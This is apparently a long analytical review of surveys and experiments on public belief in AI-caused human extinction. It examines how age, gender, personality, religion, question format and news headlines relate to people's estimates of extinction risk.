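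The median shows that about half of adults put the chance of extinction at 15% or less, so they didn't hold AI-doom belief in the strict sense. But 15% isn't a typical answer, since only four people in the example gave it, and the peak at 1% doesn't show that most people think extinction very unlikely. The minority whose high answers pull up the mean includes the believers, but probably also some people who meant "don't know" by 50%.

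Offering people ranges instead of a blank box may push their answers towards the middle. In the 2018 survey, respondents chose from seven ranges to say how likely AI was to do significant harm to at least a tenth of humanity within ten years. The average was 45%, which still tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of 15 global risks. The Center for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey, advised against taking the percentages literally, because the middle range was 40–60% and people may have centred their answers on it.

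Answer ranges may also have affected a more recent survey of people at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, the audience gave an average chance of 50.5% that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was in the 40–60% range. The question counted disempowerment, which Rethink Priorities' question did not. Interest in the subject may well predict high estimates better than age or gender does, but the survey can't separate the effect of interest from that of the question because everyone surveyed had chosen to attend.

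### Why the youngest adults agreed least

Respondents in June 2023 also read a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many prominent AI researchers had signed it. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of adults agreed and 26% disagreed. Agreement was lowest among people aged 18 to 24, though most of them still agreed.

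This seems at odds with the April survey, in which younger people were more likely to expect extinction. Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, suggests an explanation. Researchers showed the statement to 1,101 new Prolific users and asked for their reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. Among the 342 who disagreed, the most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other problems matter more, and climate change was a frequent example.

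Both age groups disagreed with the statement, but younger people were much more likely to give that reason, which is an objection to the ranking. It appeared in 43.3% of comments from people below the median age and 27.8% of comments from those above it. This is an odds ratio of 2.0, meaning that the odds of a comment including it (the chance that it did divided by the chance that it didn't) were about twice as high for the younger group. Older people more often rejected the prediction itself, denying that AI would cause extinction at all (28.4% against 19.1%), which fits the age trend from April.

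The difference on other priorities would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0027), while the one on extinction is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048). Rethink Priorities looked for age differences in several themes without having predicted them, so the weaker result could be a fluke. "Older" also meant only being over about 30, the median age of those who disagreed. The researchers did not weight the sample to match the population.

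Others who disagreed (21.6%) said that AI was not a threat yet, including one who recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Another 8.8% thought people would keep AI under control, and 5% thought AI incapable of doing such harm. Disagreement with the statement is a poor measure of disbelief in AI doom, because a person who says "not yet" may still think doom by 2100 is likely. Nor does agreement reliably show belief, since someone can consider even a small risk a global priority.

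### Threats that people name themselves

Few people name AI unprompted as a likely cause of human extinction. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults on Prolific to list the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. After weighting, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. When YouGov gave people a list to choose from in 2023, about 17% picked AI. Seeing AI on a list may make the idea seem more plausible to some people and less silly to others.

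Rethink Priorities tested whether gender, age, education, ethnicity and vote in the 2024 general election predicted who named AI, using logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes. Men tended to name AI more than women, but the data were also compatible with no difference. Education made no visible difference. Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, tended to name AI most. Only about 130 of the 1,452 people surveyed (9%) named AI, so the survey could easily miss a modest difference between groups or show one that doesn't exist.

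The three-answer limit may also explain the result for Reform voters. They were much less likely than others to name climate change, which left them an answer for another threat. The same thing could have happened in Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey of Americans, which asked for the single most likely cause of extinction. Six percent of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI, while Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change. A Democrat who sees a 20% chance of AI ending humanity and a 25% chance of climate change doing so would choose climate change, while a Republican who puts AI at 5% and climate change at 1% would choose AI. To find out which party's supporters are more worried about AI, researchers would have to ask people to rate each threat separately.

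### Loss of control in a Swedish random sample

All the studies that weigh several predictors used opt-in panels, except the Swedish survey. For that survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in Sweden in 2024 and received 1,026 replies (a 25.4% response rate). They asked whether AI will lead to each of six developments. Of the respondents, 33.9% said that AI will lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, and 9.5% expected this within ten years.

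That answer is close to AI-doom belief, but Fors Connolly and colleagues didn't model it separately. They used latent class analysis to sort people into groups with similar patterns of answers, then predicted which group each person belonged to. The optimists (47% of the sample) expected benefits and little harm, and 11% of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Of the ambivalent (42%), 65% expected it, and most also expected mass unemployment and damage to democracy. The remaining 11% of the sample were sceptics, who doubted that AI would change much for better or worse.

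Roughly four in five of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence must have been in the ambivalent group (0.42 × 0.65 = 0.27, out of a total of 0.34). So comparing ambivalent people with optimists roughly shows who held this belief, though the comparison also reflects fears about jobs and democracy.

People without higher education were more likely than those with it to be ambivalent rather than optimistic (odds ratio 1.69). For example, if 55% of the less educated people in these two groups were ambivalent, about 42% of the more educated would be. Men were more likely than women to be ambivalent (odds ratio 1.49), the reverse of the usual finding that men are more positive about AI. Younger people were also more likely to be ambivalent than older people (odds ratio 1.64), but the overall test for age fell just short of significance (p = 0.065), so this result is suggestive at best.

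Respondents who said they knew a lot about AI differed from others mainly in being less likely to be sceptics. They had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, but were not clearly more likely to be optimists than ambivalent (odds ratio 1.25). Among people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, those who claimed more knowledge tended to expect it slightly later (a correlation of 0.14), and older people tended to expect it sooner (−0.19). Both correlations were weak.

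### Conservatism and comfort with AI

Research on ideology has mostly concerned everyday uses of AI. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) asked 400 online workers how comfortable they would be relying on AI and how risky it seemed. With age, gender, income and education held constant, people who were one standard deviation more socially conservative were 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable relying on AI for medical diagnosis, 0.19 less for driverless cars and 0.15 less for AI in general.

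Conservatives were also more likely to see diagnosis by AI and driverless cars as risky (coefficients of 0.14 and 0.22). The coefficient for AI in general was only 0.08, which could be due to chance. The question about AI in general comes closest to measuring fear of advanced AI, especially since participants had just read that AI might develop its own goals and start to hurt humans. In a later experiment with 502 people, more conservative participants saw more risk in an AI that drives a car (0.27) but not in one that recommends music (0.04). Castelo and Ward conclude that the stakes of the task explain the difference. If so, conservatives should be particularly worried about extinction, where the stakes are highest, but the weak result for AI in general gives little support for this.

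Ideology may also affect views of AI through trust. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which conservatives trusted scientists less and the link between trust and support for AI depended on ideology. Such a link could weaken or reverse when politicians take sides, as the 2026 polls suggest. In April, Republicans were more favourable to AI than Democrats. Castelo and Ward measured discomfort with medical software and driverless cars around 2021, so their results are a weak basis for predicting who now expects AI to destroy society.

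### Support for oversight in Spain and Germany

In *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*, Vesely and Kim (2024) asked 1,434 people in Spain and 1,430 in Germany in September 2023 whether they supported much stricter oversight of the safety of commercial AI research. Support was 63.5% in Spain and 62.2% in Germany. As with a pause, people could want this without expecting extinction, though wanting strict rules might seem closer to doom belief than discomfort with driverless cars does.

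In the regressions, support rose by 0.08 standard deviations in Spain and 0.14 in Germany for each standard deviation of age. It didn't differ by gender or education. Altruistic people were more supportive in both countries (coefficients of 0.13 and 0.11), as were those who wait for others to try new inventions first (0.15 and 0.12). People who like taking risks were less supportive (−0.13 and −0.10). Vesely and Kim did not include ideology or knowledge of AI in the model.

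People who expected AI to replace more workers in their own occupation were less supportive of oversight, which is another reason not to treat such support as a measure of fear. The link was weak, though, and only marginally significant in Spain. Vesely and Kim suggest that some of these people may have wanted laws about jobs instead, or may have thought that safety rules would help companies sell AI by making people trust it.

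The findings on caution might carry over to doom belief, since people who avoid risks could also be quicker to see them. The age finding probably doesn't carry over, because older people in the American data were more supportive of a pause but less likely to expect extinction. Ranking age groups by their support for regulation would therefore probably reverse their order on fear of extinction.

### Gender, age, education, ideology and knowledge

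The table separates answers about extinction or loss of control from answers about liking, trusting or regulating AI. SD stands for standard deviations.

| Characteristic | Extinction or loss of control | Liking, trust and regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men more often ambivalent in Sweden (odds ratio 1.49); no clear gap in Britain | US women less supportive of AI (0.17 SD); no gap on oversight in Spain or Germany |
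| Age | Younger people more inclined to expect extinction in the US; weak sign of the same in Sweden (1.64) | Older people less supportive of AI in 2018 and more in favour of a pause or oversight |
| Education | Less educated people more often ambivalent in Sweden (1.69); no link in Britain | US graduates more supportive of AI (0.18 SD); no link with oversight |
| Ideology | People on the right named AI more often in the US and Britain, perhaps because fewer chose climate change | US conservatives less comfortable with AI (0.13 to 0.19 SD) |
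| Knowledge of AI | No clear link in Sweden (1.25) | US programmers more supportive of AI (0.30 SD) |

Age is the best-supported predictor of doom belief, because the two studies that come closest to measuring that belief agree on the direction. The evidence is still thin, since the American result has no published coefficient, the Swedish one is borderline, and the 2026 polls don't report views on extinction by age.

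Gender predicts general attitudes to AI more reliably than it predicts belief in doom. In Castelo and Ward's first study, women rated AI in general about seven points riskier than men did on a 100-point scale. But Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Grassini and Ree in which men and women differed in their hopes for AI but not in their expectations of doom. Zhang and Dafoe note that women were less supportive of developing advanced AI, although some commentators think it is mainly men who worry about it. Both claims could be partly right, since women seem to like AI less, while men may be somewhat more willing to believe that it could surpass humans.

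The Swedish result is the only clear one for education, and it could reflect fears about unemployment as much as fears about superintelligence. The evidence on ideology is the least consistent, because the direction of the relationship changes with the question and perhaps with the year. The Swedish researchers asked people to rate their own knowledge, which measures confidence as well as learning. Zhang and Dafoe's question about programming is more objective, but someone can write software for years without learning anything about the risks of advanced AI.

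None of these characteristics predicts an individual's views well. In Castelo and Ward's first study, demographic models explained 4% to 11% of the variation in how risky people found AI or how comfortable they were with it. Vesely and Kim's models explained 10% in Spain and 13% in Germany, even with attitudes to risk and new inventions included. These figures are for attitudes, and the share for doom belief could be higher or lower. If it is similar, people of the same age, gender, education and politics disagree about extinction almost as much as the whole population.

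## Personality, loneliness and familiarity with technology

The psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano looked at temperament rather than demographics in *P(doom) versus AI optimism* (2025), surveying 402 US residents on Prolific in June 2023. Hedrih (2026) describes the survey in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. Respondents rated statements that Guingrich and Graziano had written, including "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world". They also completed standard questionnaires on personality, self-esteem, sociability, social competence, loneliness and affinity for technology, which is roughly how much a person enjoys exploring technical systems.

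Most respondents disagreed with both statements. Opinion was more evenly spread on whether chatbots and robots would make good companions, and on whether AI should have moral rights. People who were agreeable, sociable, socially competent or high in self-esteem tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favourably, as did people with more affinity for technology. People who were lonely or neurotic (prone to anxiety and low mood) tended to view it less favourably.

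### Worry, attitude and probability

Guingrich and Graziano use "p(doom)" to mean extreme negative attitudes to AI, though they also describe it as the probability that AI will take over the world. The statements measure worry, so the answers only roughly indicate how many respondents believed in AI doom. The answers are consistent with an estimate by Rethink Priorities, which also surveyed Prolific users that month, that about half of American adults put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15% or less.

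The disagreement may have been mild, with an average p(doom) score of 3.40 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. The only source for the averages is OwnYourAI's *P(doom) Versus AI Optimism*, a summary by a company that sells AI consulting, which looks machine-written and may contain mistakes. Respondents also tended to agree that AI can harm society (5.06), almost as strongly as they agreed that it can benefit society (5.29). They were more positive about their own lives, where harm averaged 3.15 and benefit 4.20. If these figures are right, the conclusion that the public is generally positive about AI holds better for personal life than for society. *What concerns people about AI?* by Travis M. found a similar contrast among 403 Americans in October 2025, when 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives.

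Guingrich and Graziano call their online sample representative, but Prolific is an opt-in panel, nobody in the sample was over 65, and most were between 25 and 44. Older Americans like AI less than younger ones, but in 2023 they were also less inclined to expect extinction, so it's hard to say which way their absence skewed the answers. The survey also describes opinion only in June 2023, though the headline of Hedrih's March 2026 article is in the present tense. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes large advances in AI's autonomy and hacking ability within the past year, and the polls of autumn 2026 found more fear, though their questions were different.

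### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano also ran a small experiment to test whether using AI changes people's attitudes to it. They randomly assigned some respondents to talk to ChatGPT or one of two companion chatbots, Replika and Anima, for at least ten minutes just before the survey, while the rest went straight to the questions. According to OwnYourAI, the conversation made no significant difference to attitudes, except that people who had just used a chatbot were less interested in talking to another one, perhaps because they had satisfied their curiosity.

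The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If the two groups were about the same size, the standard error of the difference between their averages was

√(1/201 + 1/201) ≈ 0.10 standard deviations

and there was an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. That is larger than the gap between men and women in support for AI in 2018 (0.17). The test was also a weak one for doom belief in particular. Someone who fears what AI will be able to do in 2050 has little reason to change her mind after a chat with a 2023 program, however pleasant or stupid it was.

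### Liking technology and using AI

People with a greater affinity for technology held more favourable views in Guingrich and Graziano's survey, but other measures of familiarity give mixed results. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 Americans on Prolific about the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. People without programming skills expected somewhat worse consequences (a correlation of 0.16) but were not significantly more afraid (0.14). *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) reports P(doom) estimates from 664 engineering students, on a scale from 0 to 100. The estimates were sharply divided. Students with high and low estimates differed in socioeconomic status, but not significantly in department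 or gender.

In a 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This is the opposite of what the affinity result would suggest. Even if only 100 frequent users and 400 non-users had answered, the margin of error on that 26-point gap would be about 11 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

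One possible reason is that using AI convinces people it is powerful, which they have to believe before they can fear it will wipe out humanity. Age could also explain some of the gap, since frequent users in 2023 were probably younger than average and younger Americans were more inclined to expect extinction. Affinity for technology also differs from use. Someone can enjoy tinkering with gadgets but rarely use a chatbot, and an office worker may use one all day because her employer requires it.

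Affinity may partly reflect a wider faith in progress. *Conditional Values* (2026) compares attitudes to AI across countries and reports that belief in the benefits of science and technology was the most consistent predictor of a favourable view. Removing that question from the statistical model lowered its accuracy by only about 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, so the other questions must have supplied most of the same information. These were judgements of AI in general, and people with great faith in technology might also be more likely to believe that superintelligence is possible.

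### How much personality could matter

Guingrich and Graziano examined at least eleven characteristics besides demographics: five personality traits, affinity for technology, sociability, social competence, self-esteem, loneliness and whether the person had a mental health diagnosis. If none of these had a real link with attitudes to AI, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 43% (1 − 0.95¹¹).

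Several signs of social ease all went with favourable views of AI, a pattern that a single fluke wouldn't produce. But these results may be one finding that turned up several times, because lonely people are more likely than others to be neurotic and to have low self-esteem. The personality questionnaire also had only ten questions, two for each trait, so any individual's score is rough.

In a sample of 402 people, a correlation as small as 0.10 is statistically significant. Personality researchers often find correlations of around 0.2 between traits and attitudes. If the correlation between neuroticism and worry about AI were 0.2, a person of above-average neuroticism would have about a 56% chance of being more worried than average, only slightly higher than the 50% expected by chance.

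Other psychologists' results only partly agree. Stein and colleagues, in *Attitudes towards AI* (2024), also found that agreeable people viewed AI more positively, which makes agreeableness the best supported of these traits. But Schepman and Rodway (2023), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, found more positive attitudes among introverts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sociable people are more optimistic about AI. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (2026) cites a study in which agreeable people and neurotic people were both more supportive of strict AI regulation, so agreeable people may like AI and still want rules for it.

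Neurotic people may be gloomier about most things. In the 2023 YouGov poll, one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine listed causes of human extinction, including an alien invasion. If the overall share concerned about AI was between the 37% found among non-users and the 63% found among frequent users, these people made up about a sixth to a quarter of those concerned about AI. Travis M. found that 16 worries about AI, from low-quality content to superintelligence, tended to go together, with an average correlation of 0.48. So a link with neuroticism could reflect general unease about AI or the world and have little to do with a forecast of extinction. A researcher could test this by asking the same people about nuclear war and pandemics and checking whether neurotic people rate AI as worse than those.

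### Religion and the end of the world

Few researchers have measured both religious belief and fear of an AI catastrophe. Coelho and colleagues came close, because their scale for fear of the singularity included concern that AI will surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable. The average score was 3.38 on a five-point scale, slightly on the fearful side of the midpoint, and women were more afraid than men.

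More religious people expected worse consequences from the singularity (a correlation of 0.21), but the link between religiosity and fear was not significant (0.15). The true correlations could easily be the same, because with 159 people the 95% ranges are roughly 0.06 to 0.35 for consequences and −0.01 to 0.30 for fear. The questions about bad consequences also included outcomes much less serious than catastrophe, such as an increase in loneliness. Nearly half of the sample was not at all religious.

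Travis M. used one regression to test whether twelve characteristics, including religiosity, spirituality, politics and knowledge of AI, predicted average concern across all 16 worries about AI, most of which have nothing to do with extinction. Spiritual people were slightly more concerned (a coefficient of 0.12, p = 0.003), and so were women (0.25, p = 0.008), but religiosity made no significant difference. A strict correction for multiple tests would require p to be below about 0.004, and only spirituality meets that threshold. Together, the twelve characteristics explained 8% of the variation in concern.

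Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 US adults, from several religious groups and none, about their beliefs in an approaching end of the world (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). Nearly one in three thought the world would end in their lifetime. Each person then read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random, and rated how severe it was. The technological risks included unregulated AI. People who thought the end was near rated the risk as more severe, and so did people who thought humans would cause the end. Both links held when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

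There is only thin evidence that people who expect the apocalypse also expect AI to bring it about. Only about 280 people can have read about technology, and the reported results combine all five kinds of risk. Rating a risk as severe is also different from thinking it likely. The belief about AI may instead come first, because someone who already expects AI to kill everyone by 2050 will naturally say that the end is near and that humans will cause it. Billet told DW that some people take the end of the world to mean extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation.

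Religious expectations could also make AI doom less believable, because people who are sure that God will decide when the world ends have a reason to doubt that AI will end it. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were especially likely to think that a divine force would end the world, and people who thought so were less willing to support extreme measures against global risks, such as martial law. In 2023, 62% of Americans told YouGov that an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 44% for AI.

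### Distrust and conspiracy beliefs

The evidence on distrust is about attitudes to AI, not expectations of catastrophe. According to Coelho and colleagues, Stein's team found more negative attitudes among people inclined to believe in conspiracies, and Schepman and Rodway found the same among people who distrust corporations. People who generally trust others were more positive. The questionnaire in *Attitudes towards AI* uses a single scale from aversion to enthusiasm, so someone who hates AI art and someone who expects extinction could get the same score.

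Distrust might well have a different effect on doom belief. People who think AI companies are reckless may find a catastrophe easier to imagine. But much of the public warning about extinction has come from the leaders of these companies, and in the September 2026 Public First poll 26% of Americans thought such warnings were marketing. The people who distrust the companies most may be the least willing to believe these warnings.

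### Why a link with anxiety doesn't refute the belief

A psychological explanation of a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, argues that some well-informed people warn of extinction because they have incentives to do so. The letter assumes that the dangers are unrealistic, so a reader who doesn't already agree learns only why someone might exaggerate them.

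A correlation between neuroticism and estimates of AI risk can't show whose estimates are more accurate, because it only compares respondents with each other. Suppose calm people put the chance of extinction at 5% on average and anxious people put it at 15%. The survey would find the same gap whether the true chance was 1%, 10% or 40%. Both groups would overestimate the risk if it was 1% and underestimate it if it was 40%, in which case the anxious group would be closer to the truth.

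Anxious people may also have good reasons for what they believe. A nervous person might read more about the dangers of AI than a relaxed one and find the arguments convincing. Her temperament would explain why she looked into the subject, but the arguments could still be sound.

Psychological explanations matter to anyone who wants to rely on another person's judgement. If someone would expect disaster whatever they had read, their fear is no evidence that disaster is coming. But a survey correlation can't show that a particular person is like this. At a correlation of 0.2, neuroticism accounts for only 4% of the variation in people's answers, and some of the rest may come from what they know.

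People who are worried about AI could misuse these findings in the same way, by dismissing optimists as cheerful people who have plenty of friends and like technology. Affinity for technology might lead someone to overlook its risks, or it might come with a better sense of what machines can't do. Either would fit the correlation that Guingrich and Graziano found.

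## Experiments that change the question or the information

Guingrich and Graziano could not change people's loneliness or agreeableness to test the effect on their views of AI. Researchers can, however, control what respondents read before they answer and the form in which they answer. If a computer randomly assigns 400 people to two versions of a survey, the groups will be roughly alike in age, politics and anxiety, and also in traits nobody measured. If their average answers then differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can conclude that the difference between the versions caused it, which they could not conclude from a regression.

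Random assignment doesn't show what people were thinking when they answered. If one version of a question produces lower numbers, respondents may have changed their minds about AI, or they may have expressed the same opinion differently.

### Percentages and odds

The biggest change in answers came from a test without random assignment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) estimated various risks to humanity. For comparison, FRI also asked 912 college graduates the questions about extinction. Their median estimates were a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause.

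FRI then went back to the same people with a list of ten events and their actual probabilities, including a tossed coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents filled in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. The estimate for AI was 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%, or 1 in 50.

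The respondents' first answers had looked sensible. The public's 5% fell between the median superforecaster's 1% chance of extinction from any cause and the median expert's 6%, both reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, joked in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), that FRI could have just asked random people on the internet. The second round shows that such a match may mean little. At the time of the interview, FRI had not yet repeated the test with experts or superforecasters.

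It is hard to say what caused the drop, because FRI changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time. FRI was also asking people a second time, and people who see a question again beside a list of very rare events may reasonably suspect that their first answer was too high. Readers of FRI's announcement suggested testing other versions of the question. One would keep the rare events but express their probabilities as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. Another would keep the "1 in X" format but use only more common events, such as dying in a car accident (1 in 100). Researchers could separate the effect of the format from that of the examples by randomly assigning people to these versions and the original.

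The examples clearly affected some people's answers. Rodriguez and Harris report that when FRI later removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. Someone who picks the lowest number available will answer 1 in 10 million if the list ends there, but 1 in 300,000 if it ends there instead. The second figure is 33 times higher, even though her opinion hasn't changed.

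Neither median is convincing as a literal belief, because few people can have compared the risk from AI with the risk from earthquakes and settled on the ratio it implies. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's annual risk of dying in an earthquake at 1 in 9 million. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, a 2% chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,900 a year, so a respondent who meant it would think AI more than 2,000 times as likely as an earthquake to kill her in a given year. A 1 in 30 million chance is about 1 in 2.3 billion a year, which would make AI about 260 times less likely to kill her than an earthquake.

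Answers can also vary widely between surveys that use the same format. Rethink Priorities' respondents gave a median probability of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 2% for FRI's. FRI's respondents were all graduates and rated several threats in one survey, either of which might have lowered their estimates.

The test provides little evidence about AI-doom belief in the strict sense. The median respondent didn't hold the belief in either round, and a median can fall a long way even if the most worried tenth of the sample don't change their answers. The "1 in X" format also suits doubters better than believers. Someone whose P(doom) is 70% would have to write "1 in 1.43", and with whole numbers could only choose between 1 in 2 (50%) and 1 in 1 (certainty).

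### Why people overstate small probabilities

The smallest natural answer above zero on a percentage scale is 1%. A respondent who thinks the chance of extinction is, say, one in a million would have to type 0.0001%, and hardly anyone talks like that. Zero seems to rule extinction out, so she writes 1% or 2% and overstates her own view by a factor of at least 10,000. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies over percentages for probabilities below 1%, because percentages then need decimals.

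Karger thinks that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He mentions Lina Khan, who was chair of the US Federal Trade Commission when a New York Times podcast asked her how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In his paraphrase, she said that she had to be an optimist, and then that the chance was not zero but maybe 15%. People who work with such estimates find 15% alarming, but in ordinary conversation it may just mean "probably not".

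People generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", even though the probabilities are equal, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*. If so, a person with a given level of unease would give a higher probability when answering in percentages than in the "1 in X" format. This could partly explain the direction of FRI's result, but surely not its size, a factor of 600,000.

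There is a mathematical description of the way people misjudge probabilities, which *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) attributes to Zhang and Maloney. It uses odds in the technical sense, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In its simplest form, leaving out a constant,

log(stated odds) = γ × log(true odds)

where γ is a number below 1 that pulls every estimate towards the middle. If γ is 0.5, the stated odds are the square root of the true ones. A chance of 1 in 10,000 then turns into odds of about 1 to 100, or roughly 1%, while a 99% chance shrinks to about 91%. Small probabilities suffer most in relative terms, since the first estimate is a hundred times too high and the second is only eight points too low. Zhang and Maloney studied people's estimates of frequencies that they had seen or remembered. Nobody has seen human extinction, so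 applying the formula to it is a guess, though the mistake is of the right kind.

Switching to odds doesn't solve the problem, because people make mistakes with odds too. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* reports that 20% of German and US participants couldn't say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk, and that almost 30% couldn't do the same for 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Someone who thinks a bigger X in "1 in X" means a bigger risk might answer "1 in 50 million" to mean that the risk is very high. FRI's graduates were probably better at this than the general public, but some of the very low answers could still be mistakes. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, which FRI's list of examples required.

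Researchers can test which question format produces the most accurate answers by asking people about risks with known probabilities, such as being killed by lightning or a falling fridge, varying the format at random and comparing the answers with official statistics. FRI had begun such an experiment by 2024. After it had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up.

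### Longer descriptions of the dangers

Clearer Thinking, the website that published the study by Travis M., tested whether fuller descriptions make people more concerned. It randomly assigned 200 of its 403 participants to read a one-sentence definition of each of the 16 worries about AI. The other 203 read the same sentence followed by a longer account with examples. The one-sentence definition of superintelligence already included possible harm to humanity. The longer version added a request to imagine a billion AIs, each smarter than any human, and a warning that all life on earth could end if a superintelligence went wrong.

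People who read the long versions were only 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not a statistically significant difference. Travis M. concludes that the extra information made no difference, which is a little too strong. If we assume that individual averages had a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, which is plausible for a scale like this, the 95% range for the true effect runs from −0.03 to 0.31. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

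The average also covers all 16 worries. If the long description had raised concern about superintelligence by a full point and changed nothing else, the average would have risen by only 0.06 (1/16), which is too small to notice. The result is therefore better evidence about concern over AI in general than about fear of catastrophe.

Travis M. suggests that participants may already have had stable views, since 74% claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI. They may also have been too worried already to become much more worried, or their concern may depend on their values as much as on facts. The second explanation is doubtful for participants in general, because the median participant's average score was 2.63 out of 4, which left plenty of room for an increase.

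### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments on warnings are by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists tested some critics' claim that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and reproducing social biases. They ran three experiments on Prolific with a total of 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

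In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the results.

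The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, 0.28 is a quarter of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen reader of the headlines would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 57% of the time. The effect is small but larger than the 2018 gender gap in support for AI (0.17), so a few minutes of reading can apparently shift opinion by as much as some demographic groups differ.

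It is less certain that the headlines made people think a catastrophe was more likely. The capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so it mixed what AI could do with what people expect it to do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. The effects on catastrophe described in the article all come from the capability question.

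The third experiment also measured capability on a ten-point scale, where the same headlines had an effect of 0.31. This effect was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (69 across the three experiments). It amounts to about 3% of the scale's range, roughly half the 6% for the effect of 0.25 on the five-point scale. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to make much of the exact size of either effect.

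The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms too (0.18 points). In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop fits the critics' theory, but it just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher. In the University of Zurich release, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

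Respondents rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about as highly as that of present harms. They probably gave a high number to anything that sounded very bad, without comparing the items, rather than believing that an existential catastrophe would matter about as much as biased software. In any survey that asks for ratings of several dangers, the order in which people rank them can therefore be more informative than the distances between the ratings.

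### An evening at Harvard

The median view in an audience at Harvard University moved further than the views of Hoes and Gilardi's readers. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares also wrote the report on the audience survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

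Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 answered both before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose a whole band, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but this can happen when a few people near the middle cross a boundary. Most people (54) stayed in the same band, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

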